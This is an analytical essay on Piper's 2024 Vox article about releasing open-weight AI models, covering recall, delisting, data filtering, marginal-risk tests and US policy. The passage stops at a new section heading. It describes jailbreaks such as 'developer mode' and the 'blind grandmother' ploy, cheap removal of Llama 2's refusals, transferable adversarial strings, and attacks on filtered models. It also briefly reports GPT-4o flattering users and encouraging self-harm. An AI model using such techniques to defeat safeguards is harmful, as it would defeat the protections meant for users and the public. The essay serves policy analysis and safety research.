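# Kelsey Piper on open-sourcing the most powerful AI models (Vox, 2024)

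## What Piper's article argued in February 2024

In February 2024 Kelsey Piper, then a senior writer for the Future Perfect section of the US news site Vox, asked whether AI companies should let anyone download their most powerful models. Vox launched the section in 2018 to cover the critical issues of the day from the standpoint of effective altruism, as Piper recounted in *Future Perfect*, a talk on the section's first year. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Piper's article is short and relies heavily on interviews, but it contains an argument, and following it requires a few technical terms.

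### Weights, safeguards and licences

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The largest version of Llama 2, which Facebook's parent company Meta released in July 2023, has about 70 billion of them. Training slowly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. This takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying the finished file takes little of either. Anyone who has the weights and a computer big enough to hold them can run the model and alter it.

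People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. This changes how the model behaves but leaves most of what it has learned in place. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot and to teach the chatbot to refuse certain requests. These trained refusals are one kind of safeguard. The other kind is a filter, separate software that checks the user's input before it reaches the model or the model's output before it reaches the user. Piper gives examples of both. Chatbots politely decline to write a computer virus or solve a CAPTCHA (the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out), and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E blocks any request that names a specific person.

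Whether a filter works depends on where the model runs. People use hosted models such as GPT and Claude through the developer's website or programming interface and never get the weights, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Every request goes through computers the developer controls, so the developer can block it or close the account behind it. In January 2024, OpenAI closed the account of the firm that had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. *What Is Open AI*, an explainer from the US think tank Third Way, uses this case to show what the developer of an openly released model could not have done.

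An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. The strict sense of the term also requires a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the model. Llama 2 came with an acceptable use policy, and Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) pointed out that the release was not technically open source. Many writers ignore the distinction. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* applies "open source" to any model with freely available, modifiable weights, and Piper does the same.

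Piper's looser use of "open source" doesn't weaken her argument, which depends only on people being able to download the model. Elizabeth Seger, a technology policy researcher at the British think tank Demos, said in a podcast interview later in 2024, Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, that a licence won't stop someone set on causing serious damage.

### Why the question came up when it did

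Llama 2 was an odd model to worry about because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of it. When Meta released Llama 2, its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, called the Llama models "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence and said, according to Axios, that Meta was not aiming to create it.

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would build and open-source general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* notes that Meta had already released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, and that Llama 3 was on the way. Smaller firms such as the French company Mistral AI also published weights, but Meta was the only established Silicon Valley giant committed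 to doing so. Anyone who believed Zuckerberg had reason to expect that Meta would eventually release a frontier model that anybody could download.

At the end of January, fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the internet. Piper uses them as her example of something the maker of an image generator would want to prevent. She does not say which generator produced them, and her argument does not depend on it.

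### The argument in steps

Piper's main source on the technical side is Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. She does not number her steps, but they come apart easily enough:

1. A developer who wants to prevent some use of a model has two means of doing it: train the model to refuse, or filter what goes in and what comes out.
2. The filter is no part of the weights. People who have downloaded the weights run the model without it, so that, as Ladish puts it, "there's no possibility of filtering".
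3. The refusals are in the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Those who lack the skill can wait until somebody else posts an "uncensored" version on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.
4. Copies survive deletion. If the developer takes the model down, everyone who already has it can go on using it.
5. The developer's control over what people do with the model therefore ends at release.

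Step 3 is the one that needs evidence, and Piper cites Palisade's finding that it could remove the refusals from Llama 2 for around $200 while keeping the model helpful. Ladish says that "with currently known techniques", a developer who releases the weights cannot keep people from the model's full capabilities. He is right to qualify the claim, because somebody might yet invent a refusal that survives fine-tuning, though it is hard to see how to protect a filter that the user can simply choose not to run. In August 2026, the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* still assumed that anybody could download a model trained not to hack and retrain it to hack.

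Step 4 is that a release is irreversible, because a developer cannot withdraw copies of the weights once others hold them. As Piper puts it, there are "no takebacks". Seger thinks people overstate this, since the big hosting sites can remove a model and most people who wanted it would then struggle to find it.

Piper opens her piece with evidence that developers have poor control over the chatbots they host, which makes giving up that control less of a loss. People get around a chatbot's refusals by announcing that it is in "developer mode", or by asking for help with a CAPTCHA on behalf of a blind grandmother. But developers close these loopholes as they find them, and they can no longer do so once the weights are released. The safeguards on a hosted model are therefore still worth more, even if they are flawed, because the developer can keep repairing them.

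Piper claims more than her argument supports when she writes that open source makes it "completely impossible" to prevent the use of AI for deepfake pornography, harassment, impersonation and terrorism. She shows only that the developer cannot prevent it. The police and the courts can still pursue the person who makes the images, and the sites where they spread can take them down. These remedies may be weak, but that is a separate question, and the answer surely differs between a fake photograph and a biological weapon.

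### From lost control to a policy

All five steps hold for any open-weight model, including one too weak to hurt anyone. With small changes they also hold for ordinary software, since nobody can recall a word processor that a million people have copied. The steps alone therefore don't show that releasing a model is wrong. Piper recognizes this and marks the point where "we move from a technical question to a policy question". To conclude that a release is wrong, one needs another premise, roughly that the model will do more harm once nobody controls it than its openness will do good. People disagree about both the harm and the good.

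The harm of a release should be measured by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models, web search and other tools already allow. Third Way reports an argument of this kind from Stanford researchers, that adapting an open model to help build chemical weapons is dangerous, but only marginally so, because the model would largely repeat what people can already find on websites. That argument holds only while models add little to what is already available, so it has to be checked again for each new model. The capability gap, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, also matters. A long gap lets everyone see what a new ability leads to while a developer can still switch it off.

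Piper accepts that the systems of early 2024 were "still very limited". She is concerned about where they were heading, because investors were putting in billions of dollars on the assumption that later systems would be far more capable. She cites Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra says existing AI is like the internet or Facebook, in that people can do harm with it but exhaustive legal restrictions would make no sense. However, she says AI might be heading quickly towards something "much more like nuclear weapons", which society has agreed that no civilian should have.

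This is a forecast, and Cotra words it as one, without specifying where the line between the two falls. Ladish says "we don't know where the bar should be". Seger told Hear This Idea that nearly everybody at the workshops she attends will grant that some future model should not be publicly downloadable, but that they disagree about which model, or when. Piper's argument therefore needs a premise that most people accept in the abstract but cannot agree on how to apply.

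Piper briefly acknowledges that openness does a lot of good. She writes that open publication of research has been "a cornerstone of progress and collaboration" among programmers since the early days of the internet. She adds that open models put AI in more hands, limit the power of governments that censor, and let important research continue without corporate interference.

A government that wants a chatbot to avoid a subject can put pressure on the company that hosts it, and a company can close the account of a researcher whose findings embarrass it. But neither they nor anyone else can do much to control how someone uses a copy of the model's weights on their own computer. This protects dissidents, but it also makes harassers harder to stop. Without a technical advance that nobody had in 2024, no rule about releases can keep the protection and prevent the harm, so the remaining question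 is for which models the benefit outweighs the harm.

Piper reports that AI researchers were "deeply torn" over open-sourcing the most powerful models. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, collected statements from both camps. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the benefits of open platforms "overwhelming". Seger and her co-authors agreed that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, but thought that for some highly capable models likely to arrive in the near future, the risks might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. The day after the White House issued its executive order on AI in autumn 2023, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on openness. New America's *Responsible Use* quotes the statement as calling the idea that only tight proprietary control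 can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

### What the interviewees wanted done

Piper reports that many researchers were lobbying for audits before release, in which a developer would check whether a system could help with activities such as convincing impersonation, cyber warfare or bioterrorism. She does not call for a ban on open models. Ladish says that a company releasing Llama 2 knows people will misuse it, so it has a duty to evaluate the model and weigh the harms against the benefits.

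The developer of a hosted model can patch a problem discovered after launch, but problems in an open-weight model need to be found before release. If anyone can remove the model's refusals for a few hundred dollars, testing it with them intact establishes very little. Evaluators therefore have to remove the refusals first, although Piper doesn't draw this conclusion herself. Ladish's proposal does not settle who checks the assessment, and a company that already wants to release a model is poorly placed to judge whether it should.

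Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said "there should be some legislation that puts liability onto open source developers." He wanted much more debate about which harms the law should cover and what sort of liability it should impose, and he wanted it to take account of benefits as well as harms. Of the three, he came closest to supporting a prohibition, adding that the maker of a very harmful technology "should have to stop".

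Piper's own example shows how hard it is to assign liability. If someone makes an uncensored image generator and other people use it to produce child pornography, is the creator at fault? If the generator is an altered copy of somebody else's model, at least three parties could be blamed: the company that released the original weights, the person who removed the safeguards, and the user. Critch's phrase could cover the first two. The legal scholar Bryan Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that developers should get no special immunity for giving a model away, because the case for immunity draws on a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits. But liability comes after the harm, so although the threat of a lawsuit may make developers more careful about deepfakes, it is a weak defence against the kind of catastrophe that Cotra has in mind.

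Cotra wants everyone, "whether they're making open source or closed source systems", to set red lines in advance and test for them. In the remark that most challenges the article's framing, she says that making a nuclear weapon available to everybody is worse than keeping it, but that much of the danger lies in building it at all. Most systems too dangerous to open-source are "probably too dangerous to be trained at all" under the practices then common in AI companies, because the weights could leak or be stolen, or customers could do harm through hosted access. Such a leak had already happened with Meta's first LLaMA, which was meant for approved researchers but was circulating online within weeks.

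If Cotra is right, the choice between open and closed is decisive only for models whose weights are too dangerous to publish but safe enough for a company with ordinary security to hold. She evidently thinks this range is narrow. Keeping the weights of a more dangerous model on the developer's own servers would not solve the problem.

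## Llama 2 and whether a release can be undone

The largest version of Llama 2 is a file of about 129 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory card. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that training it cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running a copy on rented chips cost about $4 an hour. Piper is right that there are "no takebacks" once someone has kept the file, but the phrase covers several losses, some more complete than others.

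### What the developer loses

People who call a release irreversible usually mean that the developer can't recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which has over 3 million downloads a month. If gpt-oss had shown the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked people to switch.

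The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A company that hosts a model can filter requests, look for unforeseen patterns of misuse, and inspect the examples customers upload for fine-tuning. Once people run the model on their own machines, the company hears about misuse from journalists and the police, if at all. This makes it worse that the developer can't recall the model, because faults take longer to find when nobody is watching for them.

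The developer has no accounts to close, so it can rely only on its licence. Llama 2's licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially without Meta's permission, and it barred everyone from training other language models on Llama 2's output. Meta could plausibly enforce the first rule, since so few companies are that big, but it would probably not notice one person breaking the second. Closing accounts also has limited effect, because a banned customer can often open another.

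Finally, the developer cannot force a fix on products that others have built on the model. When a company repairs a hosted model, every app that uses it gets the repair at once. With an open-weight model, each app's maker has to hear about the repair, test it and install it. Seger and colleagues point out that developers often fail to do this even with ordinary open-source software, and that AI adds a motive for refusing. Software updates generally make a program work better, but safety updates often make a model do less, so people who use an image generator to make nude art have a reason to stay on the old version.

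One of Seger's interviewers on Hear This Idea hoped that anyone using AI somewhere like a nuclear power plant would install the fix, and she agreed. That seems right, so this loss is less complete than the loss of recall, because a developer can still help the users who want help.

### Why the balance may tip towards attackers

Programmers have long argued, with good reason, that publishing code helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues ask whether this is also true of AI, using a framework by the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Shevlane and Dafoe compare how likely attackers and defenders were to get the knowledge without publication, and how well each can use it. They also consider how many people will join the search for solutions, how good the solutions are, and how easily they spread.

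Ordinary software does well on these tests. Attackers would probably have found the flaw on their own, so they learn little from its publication. A patch usually fixes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users.

AI models do worse, partly because attackers gain more from having the weights. They can strip out the safeguards and also use the model to find weaknesses in other models. Researchers working with Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna, wrote a program that searched for strings of characters that make a model obey requests it would normally refuse. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. Releasing one model's weights can therefore help attackers get past the safeguards on another company's model, even if that company keeps its own weights private.

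Defenders gain less from open models than from open-source software. Researchers understand too little about how these models work to trace most faults to a source, and they may never be able to remove every bias a model has picked up from its training data. A model's output is also partly random, so even a good fix may occasionally fail. And people who already have a copy can choose not to install a fix.

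Seger and her co-authors follow Shevlane and Dafoe in tentatively concluding that publication will favour attackers more as models become more capable and complex. They add that the balance will vary between models and that better defences may shift it back. I put most weight on their comparison with software, which shows that the answer reached for software cannot simply be reused for AI models. The comparison does not show how large the attackers' advantage is or settle the question of marginal risk.

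### Seger's reply on delisting

A year later, Seger qualified the part of this argument about recalling a model, saying on Hear This Idea that Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can delist one. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, supports her premise that a few sites matter most, reporting that Hugging Face has led since 2019.

Her examples are someone who wants to make nude images of a person they know and someone who wants to harass a politician. There are many such people, but most are not very determined. If nine in ten give up when the easy download disappears, total abuse should fall by about nine-tenths. This would not help a person whose harasser saved a copy, but it would be a large improvement, and hosted access would not have stopped every harasser either.

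As Seger herself says, the reply fails for people who want to cause mass harm. A group that spends months preparing a biological attack will not give up because a web page is gone. It needs only one copy of the model, which it may well have downloaded before anybody discovered the danger, and it may need to ask the model only a few questions. Reducing the number of people with access helps less in this case, because a single capable group could do most of the damage.

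Seger also thinks it prudent to expect leaks of private weights, and warns against relying on release decisions alone.

### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how much delisting could matter. Suppose that a new model has a 5% chance of enabling 20 units of harm a month, that the developer would discover this after 2 months, and that people would use the model for 24 months in all. If the model is hosted, the developer switches off the dangerous ability on discovery. If it is open-weight, the harm continues for the remaining 22 months. Being unable to recall the model therefore adds

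0.05 × 20 × 22 = 22 units of expected harm.

Spread over 24 months, the added harm comes to about 0.92 units a month. For the release to break even, openness has to be worth at least that much more than hosted access. If hosting sites delist the model on discovery and this stops 80% of the later misuse, the added harm falls to 4.4 units, and openness has to be worth only about 0.18 units a month more.

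Being able to withdraw a model prevents the most harm when the developer notices a problem quickly. If the developer finds the problem only after 20 months, being unable to recall the model adds just 4 units of harm, because a hosted model would have done nearly as much damage by then.

The 80% also has to be a share of the harm and not of the people. Suppose that delisting puts off 99% of misusers, but that the remaining 1% would have done 90% of the damage. Delisting then prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the break-even figure is back up at about 0.83. This is the difference between deepfakes and biological weapons put into numbers. (The example also assumes that a hosted model's weights never leak and that misusers have no equally good model to turn to. Both assumptions make openness look worse than it may be.)

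### What happened when people tried to withdraw models

Microsoft tried something close to a recall in 2025. According to the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released a model on 25 August that turns text into long conversations between up to four voices. On 5 September it removed the code after finding that people were using the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent".

Microsoft took down the larger version of its VibeVoice model after eleven days, but by then it had been copied. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face still offers that version, from a copy somebody uploaded the day before the takedown, and also restores the missing code. Microsoft had published everything under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and share the material, and AEmotion Studio holds that the licence remains in force. A developer who wants to be able to delist a model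 would do well to choose a licence that allows for it.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, provided a larger test. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to save what they could and uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. They gave the models names like "Test model" so that a search for a celebrity would not find them, and built a separate website as an index.

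By these figures, about a tenth of the models reappeared, in a form that casual users would struggle to find. That is decent evidence for Seger's reply, but weaker than it looks, because the figures count models rather than uses, and the people saving them presumably started with the most popular. Civitai had also announced the ban in advance, which gave them time to save models.

Language models with their refusals removed have become common. Palisade spent around $200 removing Llama 2's refusals. NPR found in a May 2026 report (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*) that people without any training can now do the same in minutes with free tools. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

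It is hard to say how much harm these models do, because they run on people's own computers and their developers cannot see what anybody asks them. Michigan Public reports anecdotes of use by pornographers, a would-be fraudster and an extremist, as well as legitimate uses in security research and police training. The number of listed models rose tenfold, but misuse may have grown by less, since many of the models may be near-duplicates that hardly anyone downloads.

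The count does show that hosting sites mostly aren't delisting models. In November 2026 Hugging Face removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that plenty of others remained. The same is true of deepfakes, where delisting ought to work best. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

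Seger may well be right about what the sites could do, but a developer who releases a model today cannot count on them to do it.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

If developers can't take a model back after release, they could instead release one that never learned the dangerous material. An interviewer on Hear This Idea raised this idea with Seger in 2024 and wondered whether users could fine-tune the missing knowledge back in. At the time, nobody had tested this properly on a model of any size.

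O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did so the following year. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter first flagged any document containing at least two keywords from a list, then used a small language model to check whether the flagged documents were actually about the subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, between 8% and 10% of the total.

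The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability, but far worse on questions about the removed biology. They did no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, in which a model cannot compare the possible answers.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the missing material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights) of such an attack. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. A likely reason is that the earlier safeguards hide knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the material from scratch.

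O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two chips. They think the real obstacle would be finding good training material, since the set they used and its test questions had cost over $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues, who include both lead researchers and Seger, are more cautious. They estimate that such an attack would cost perhaps tens of dollars to run, and say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the material would be.

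An easier way round the filter is to give the model a scientific paper containing the answer, which the filtered models could still use. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the paper. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the right paper can read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is fair for a simple factual question, but less convincing for a capable model that can find and combine dozens of papers for someone who would not understand them.

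Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge, which appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Filtering out hacking knowledge is also a problem because defenders often need the same knowledge as attackers. Even with biology, filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues report that one version was ineffective on gpt-oss, and they suspect that the details of the filter matter a good deal.

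O'Brien and colleagues tested only small models of a single size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, and used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to be dangerous. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting the computing power for training by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for filtering whole documents. Both methods became more effective with size, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion weights is still tiny beside Llama 2's 70 billion.

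Their best filtered model resisted a fine-tuning attack for about ten times as long as a model from which they had tried to erase the knowledge after training. But the larger the filtered model, the less fine-tuning it took, relative to the original training, to restore its medical knowledge.

Filtering does not give the developer back any control over a released model. In the invented example, it lowers the 5% or the 20 units but does not change the 22 months. It is most promising for biological weapons, where delisting is weakest, and does little about harassment, where delisting could help. Because it has to happen before training, it cannot help with models already in circulation. A developer who relies on filtering should test whether it worked by attacking the model before publishing it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had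 reported such a test before release.

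## Llama 3.1 and the case for open release

On 23 July 2024, five months after Piper's article, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version came close to the frontier. That version has 405 billion weights, almost six times as many as the largest Llama 2, and in Meta's own tests it did about as well as GPT-4o on many tasks. Meta also relaxed its licence to let people use the model's output to train other models, which Llama 2's terms had forbidden. Everything Piper wrote about lost control applies to Llama 3.1. In an open letter published the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that the benefits of open release make up for that loss.

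### What people get from the weights

Zuckerberg cited the free operating system Linux as a precedent. Big technology companies once sold their own closed versions of an older system, Unix, and few people expected free software to catch up. Linux overtook them because it was cheap, anyone could adapt it, and many programmers kept improving it. He expected open AI models to overtake closed ones in the same way.

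The most obvious benefit is price. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so hosts have to compete. Zuckerberg said developers could run the 405-billion-weight model for about half the cost of GPT-4o. They could also use it to train a much smaller model for a narrow job, a technique called distillation, and run that for even less.

Some users care more about control than price. A hospital or a bank may not be allowed to send its records to another company, but it can run the model on its own machines if it has the weights. It also knows that the model will be the same next year. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that whoever controls a widely used model decides what it may say, and that open weights let other people decide differently. In 2024 most individuals could not get this control, because the largest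 Llama 3.1 model needed a server full of expensive chips.

Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside. They also need models that stay available, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a hosted model that its developer has retired. Safety filters can also get in the way of legitimate work, such as simulating how people abuse each other online. Kapoor and colleagues say open models made it possible to discover that attacks developed on them also work on closed models. Seger and her co-authors counted the same discovery as a danger. Both are right, because the discovery revealed a weakness in the companies' safeguards to the companies and to everyone else.

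These benefits have limits. Some research, such as tracing where a bias came from, requires the training data as well as the weights. Developers of open models don't see how people use them, so they get less of the feedback that helps improve a hosted model. Open release increases competition among the firms that build products on a model, but not among the few that make the chips. Kapoor and colleagues also say that the economic benefits were largely undocumented, which matters when supporters of openness demand hard evidence of the risks.

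Meta also had business reasons for releasing Llama. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away didn't undercut its revenue. He also wrote that he had spent years building apps under Apple's restrictions and did not want to depend on another company's platform again. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports a less flattering explanation from doubters, who said that Meta came late to AI and wanted to open up the field by giving a powerful model away. A commercial motive doesn't make the arguments for open release wrong, but it suggests that Meta's commitment would last only as long as the motive did.

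### Who holds the power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had made the political case a year earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to proposals that governments license the development of the most powerful models. Under such a rule, he argued, the company that trained a powerful model would still have it, and governments could probably get it, while everyone else would get whatever limited product the company chose to sell. If the model were as powerful as the rule's supporters believe, the rule would hand that power to a very small group. Howard preferred to regulate what people do with models, since nobody can guarantee in advance that a general-purpose tool is safe in every use.

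The danger of a few companies or officials holding an enormous advantage over everyone else is the best argument for openness, partly because it gets stronger as models improve. That danger looks serious even compared with a biological attack, whereas the benefits of cheap chatbots look small.

Neither Howard nor Cotra would trust a company with a very dangerous model. Cotra concludes that the company should not build it yet, while Howard thinks the company should not be the only one to have it. Piper considers only whether models should be open or closed, which leaves out Cotra's option of not building the model yet.

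Whether Howard's conclusion follows depends on what other people can do with their copies. Zuckerberg argues in his letter that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their far greater computing power to keep small groups of bad actors in check. That is plausible for fraud and perhaps for hacking, where a defender can use the same model to search for the same weakness. It is much less plausible for a pathogen, because a health service with a million chips still has to develop, manufacture and administer a vaccine. Greater computing power also does little to help a woman whose classmate has made a fake nude of her.

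Zuckerberg also argued that America's rivals would get closed weights anyway, since spies are good at stealing files that fit on a thumb drive. This is a reason to expect a hostile state to get the model, but it justifies giving the model to everyone else only if that state is the only threat worth worrying about.

One compromise is to allow open models but keep them some distance behind the frontier. Ben Brooks, former head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, argued against this in 2025. Outside researchers would always be studying older models, and businesses that wanted the best one would have to rent it from the companies whose power Howard worries about. Someone would also have to decide where the frontier is and punish developers who got too close to it, including those in other countries. But a delay may be worth these drawbacks if it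 gives people time to find out what a new ability does.

### The marginal-risk test

In the same month as Piper's article, Kapoor and colleagues published a method for deciding how much harm a release adds. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, among them Meta and Hugging Face. The method has six steps, and they worked through it for fake pornographic images of real people:

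1. *Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.* Here they are individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who make images of public figures or of people they know.
2. *Ask how large the risk is without open models.* People have long done this with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot built on older technology produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
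3. *Ask what defences already exist.* Social media companies can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns across sites.
4. *Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.* Somebody can fine-tune an open image model on photographs of one person, after which people with no skill can use it. A closed developer can block such requests. There were already several documented cases with real victims.
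5. *Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.* The models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can pull them back, though sites can remove versions built for the purpose.
6. *State the assumptions and uncertainties.* Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" here and that defence looks hard. They agree with Piper on this harm, although the other side often cites their paper. But the finding counts against releasing certain image generators and hardly bears on Meta's release of Llama 3.1, which produces text. That distinction is easy to miss in an article about "open source AI" as a whole.

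For bioterrorism, they check a 2023 paper by Gopal and others against the six steps instead of working through all six themselves. The paper warned that open weights could let people without training obtain and create a pandemic pathogen. It defines the threat clearly enough, but it does not estimate how likely such an attack is without AI, or compare the model's help with what people can find on the internet. It also leaves out important defences, such as controls on buying raw materials and DNA synthesis machines. Two studies from early 2024 did make the comparison with the internet and found no significant increase in access to the information an attacker would need. Information may not be the main obstacle, since the attacker still has to do the laboratory work.

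Meta ran a comparison of this kind before it released Llama 3.1. According to its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), pairs of people spent six hours planning an imaginary chemical or biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with the model as well. The model made no significant difference. The test covered six hours of planning, not making a weapon, and Meta wanted to release the model, but this is at least the right sort of evidence.

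By this test, open release has been shown to add to the risk from deepfakes, but not to the risk of bioterrorism. A risk that nobody has measured could be small or large. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined left out part of the analysis, including the one by Seger and her co-authors on cyberattacks, but they say this does not make the studies wrong. Evidence about deepfakes accumulates as individual people are harmed, whereas the first clear evidence of the bioterrorism risk might be a pandemic.

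The test also doesn't settle whether to release a model. It offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, as its authors acknowledge, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Someone has to decide while the evidence is missing. Supporters of openness will say that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict. Placing it on whoever wants to release would forbid nearly everything if the rule applied to every conceivable harm. The rule is reasonable, though, for the few harms that could kill very large numbers of people, because a government can restrict a later model but cannot undo a release.

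### What the US government decided

The autumn 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to report on open weights. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy. The agency asked for public comments in February 2024 and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on 30 July, a week after Llama 3.1 came out. "Dual-use" here means that a model could seriously threaten security or public health as well as do useful work.

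NTIA adopted the marginal-risk approach, comparing open weights with closed models and other technology. It concluded that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", as quoted in the law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The conclusion applied to the models of the time. NTIA thought the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

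NTIA relied on the comments, existing research and the factors listed in the executive order, and ran no experiments of its own. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reproduces a passage in which NTIA acknowledged that even with a perfect forecast of what models will be able to do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult." NTIA also said that it could offer little insight into future models, the ones that worried Piper and Cotra.

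NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor the risks. The government would collect evidence by encouraging standards and transparency and by supporting research, compare that evidence with thresholds for each risk, and act if a model crossed one, possibly by restricting the release of weights. So NTIA would have changed its view if good evidence showed that open weights added a serious harm, beyond what closed models and other tools made possible, and that the harm outweighed the benefits. It did not say how much harm that would take, and without a figure, two officials could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to act.

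The programme also had no law behind it. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, less than six months after the report.

### Small steps

Every new model can pass a test that compares it with the tools already available, even as the total risk keeps growing. Suppose existing tools carry 100 units of risk a year, and a model passes if it adds less than 5%. Ten releases that add 4% each would all pass, raising the risk to about 148 units. This happens partly because nobody can withdraw a released model, so it becomes part of what the next one is compared with. Two developers with similar models can even use each other's releases to justify their own, since each can truthfully say that its model adds little risk beyond the other's.

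The government could also track the total risk, which is what NTIA's thresholds were for. Kapoor and colleagues' method permits this because it allows comparisons with baselines other than the present. If the government keeps 100 as the baseline and sets a limit of 120, the first four releases bring the risk to about 117 and the fifth brings it to about 122. The sixth can then be stopped if somebody has the legal power to stop it.

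Irreversibility weakens the reply more when each release adds more risk. An agency that measures the risk only after each release cannot get back from 122 to 117, but it could have avoided this small overshoot by setting the limit a little lower. If the fifth model had added 50 units instead of 5, the agency would have found out at 167, with no way to reverse the increase. Monitoring suits harms that grow gradually and leave victims who can be counted, as deepfakes do, but it is a poor defence against a model that suddenly makes a rare and catastrophic act much easier.

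The agency can do better by testing models before release, and by testing closed models too. If a closed model can already help a novice make a pathogen, an open one will probably be able to before long, so testing closed models gives warning while there is still time to act. That works only while open models trail the frontier, and Llama 3.1 shortened the warning by coming so close. The delay that Brooks opposes is therefore useful even to people who want most models to be open.

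### Meta's change of course

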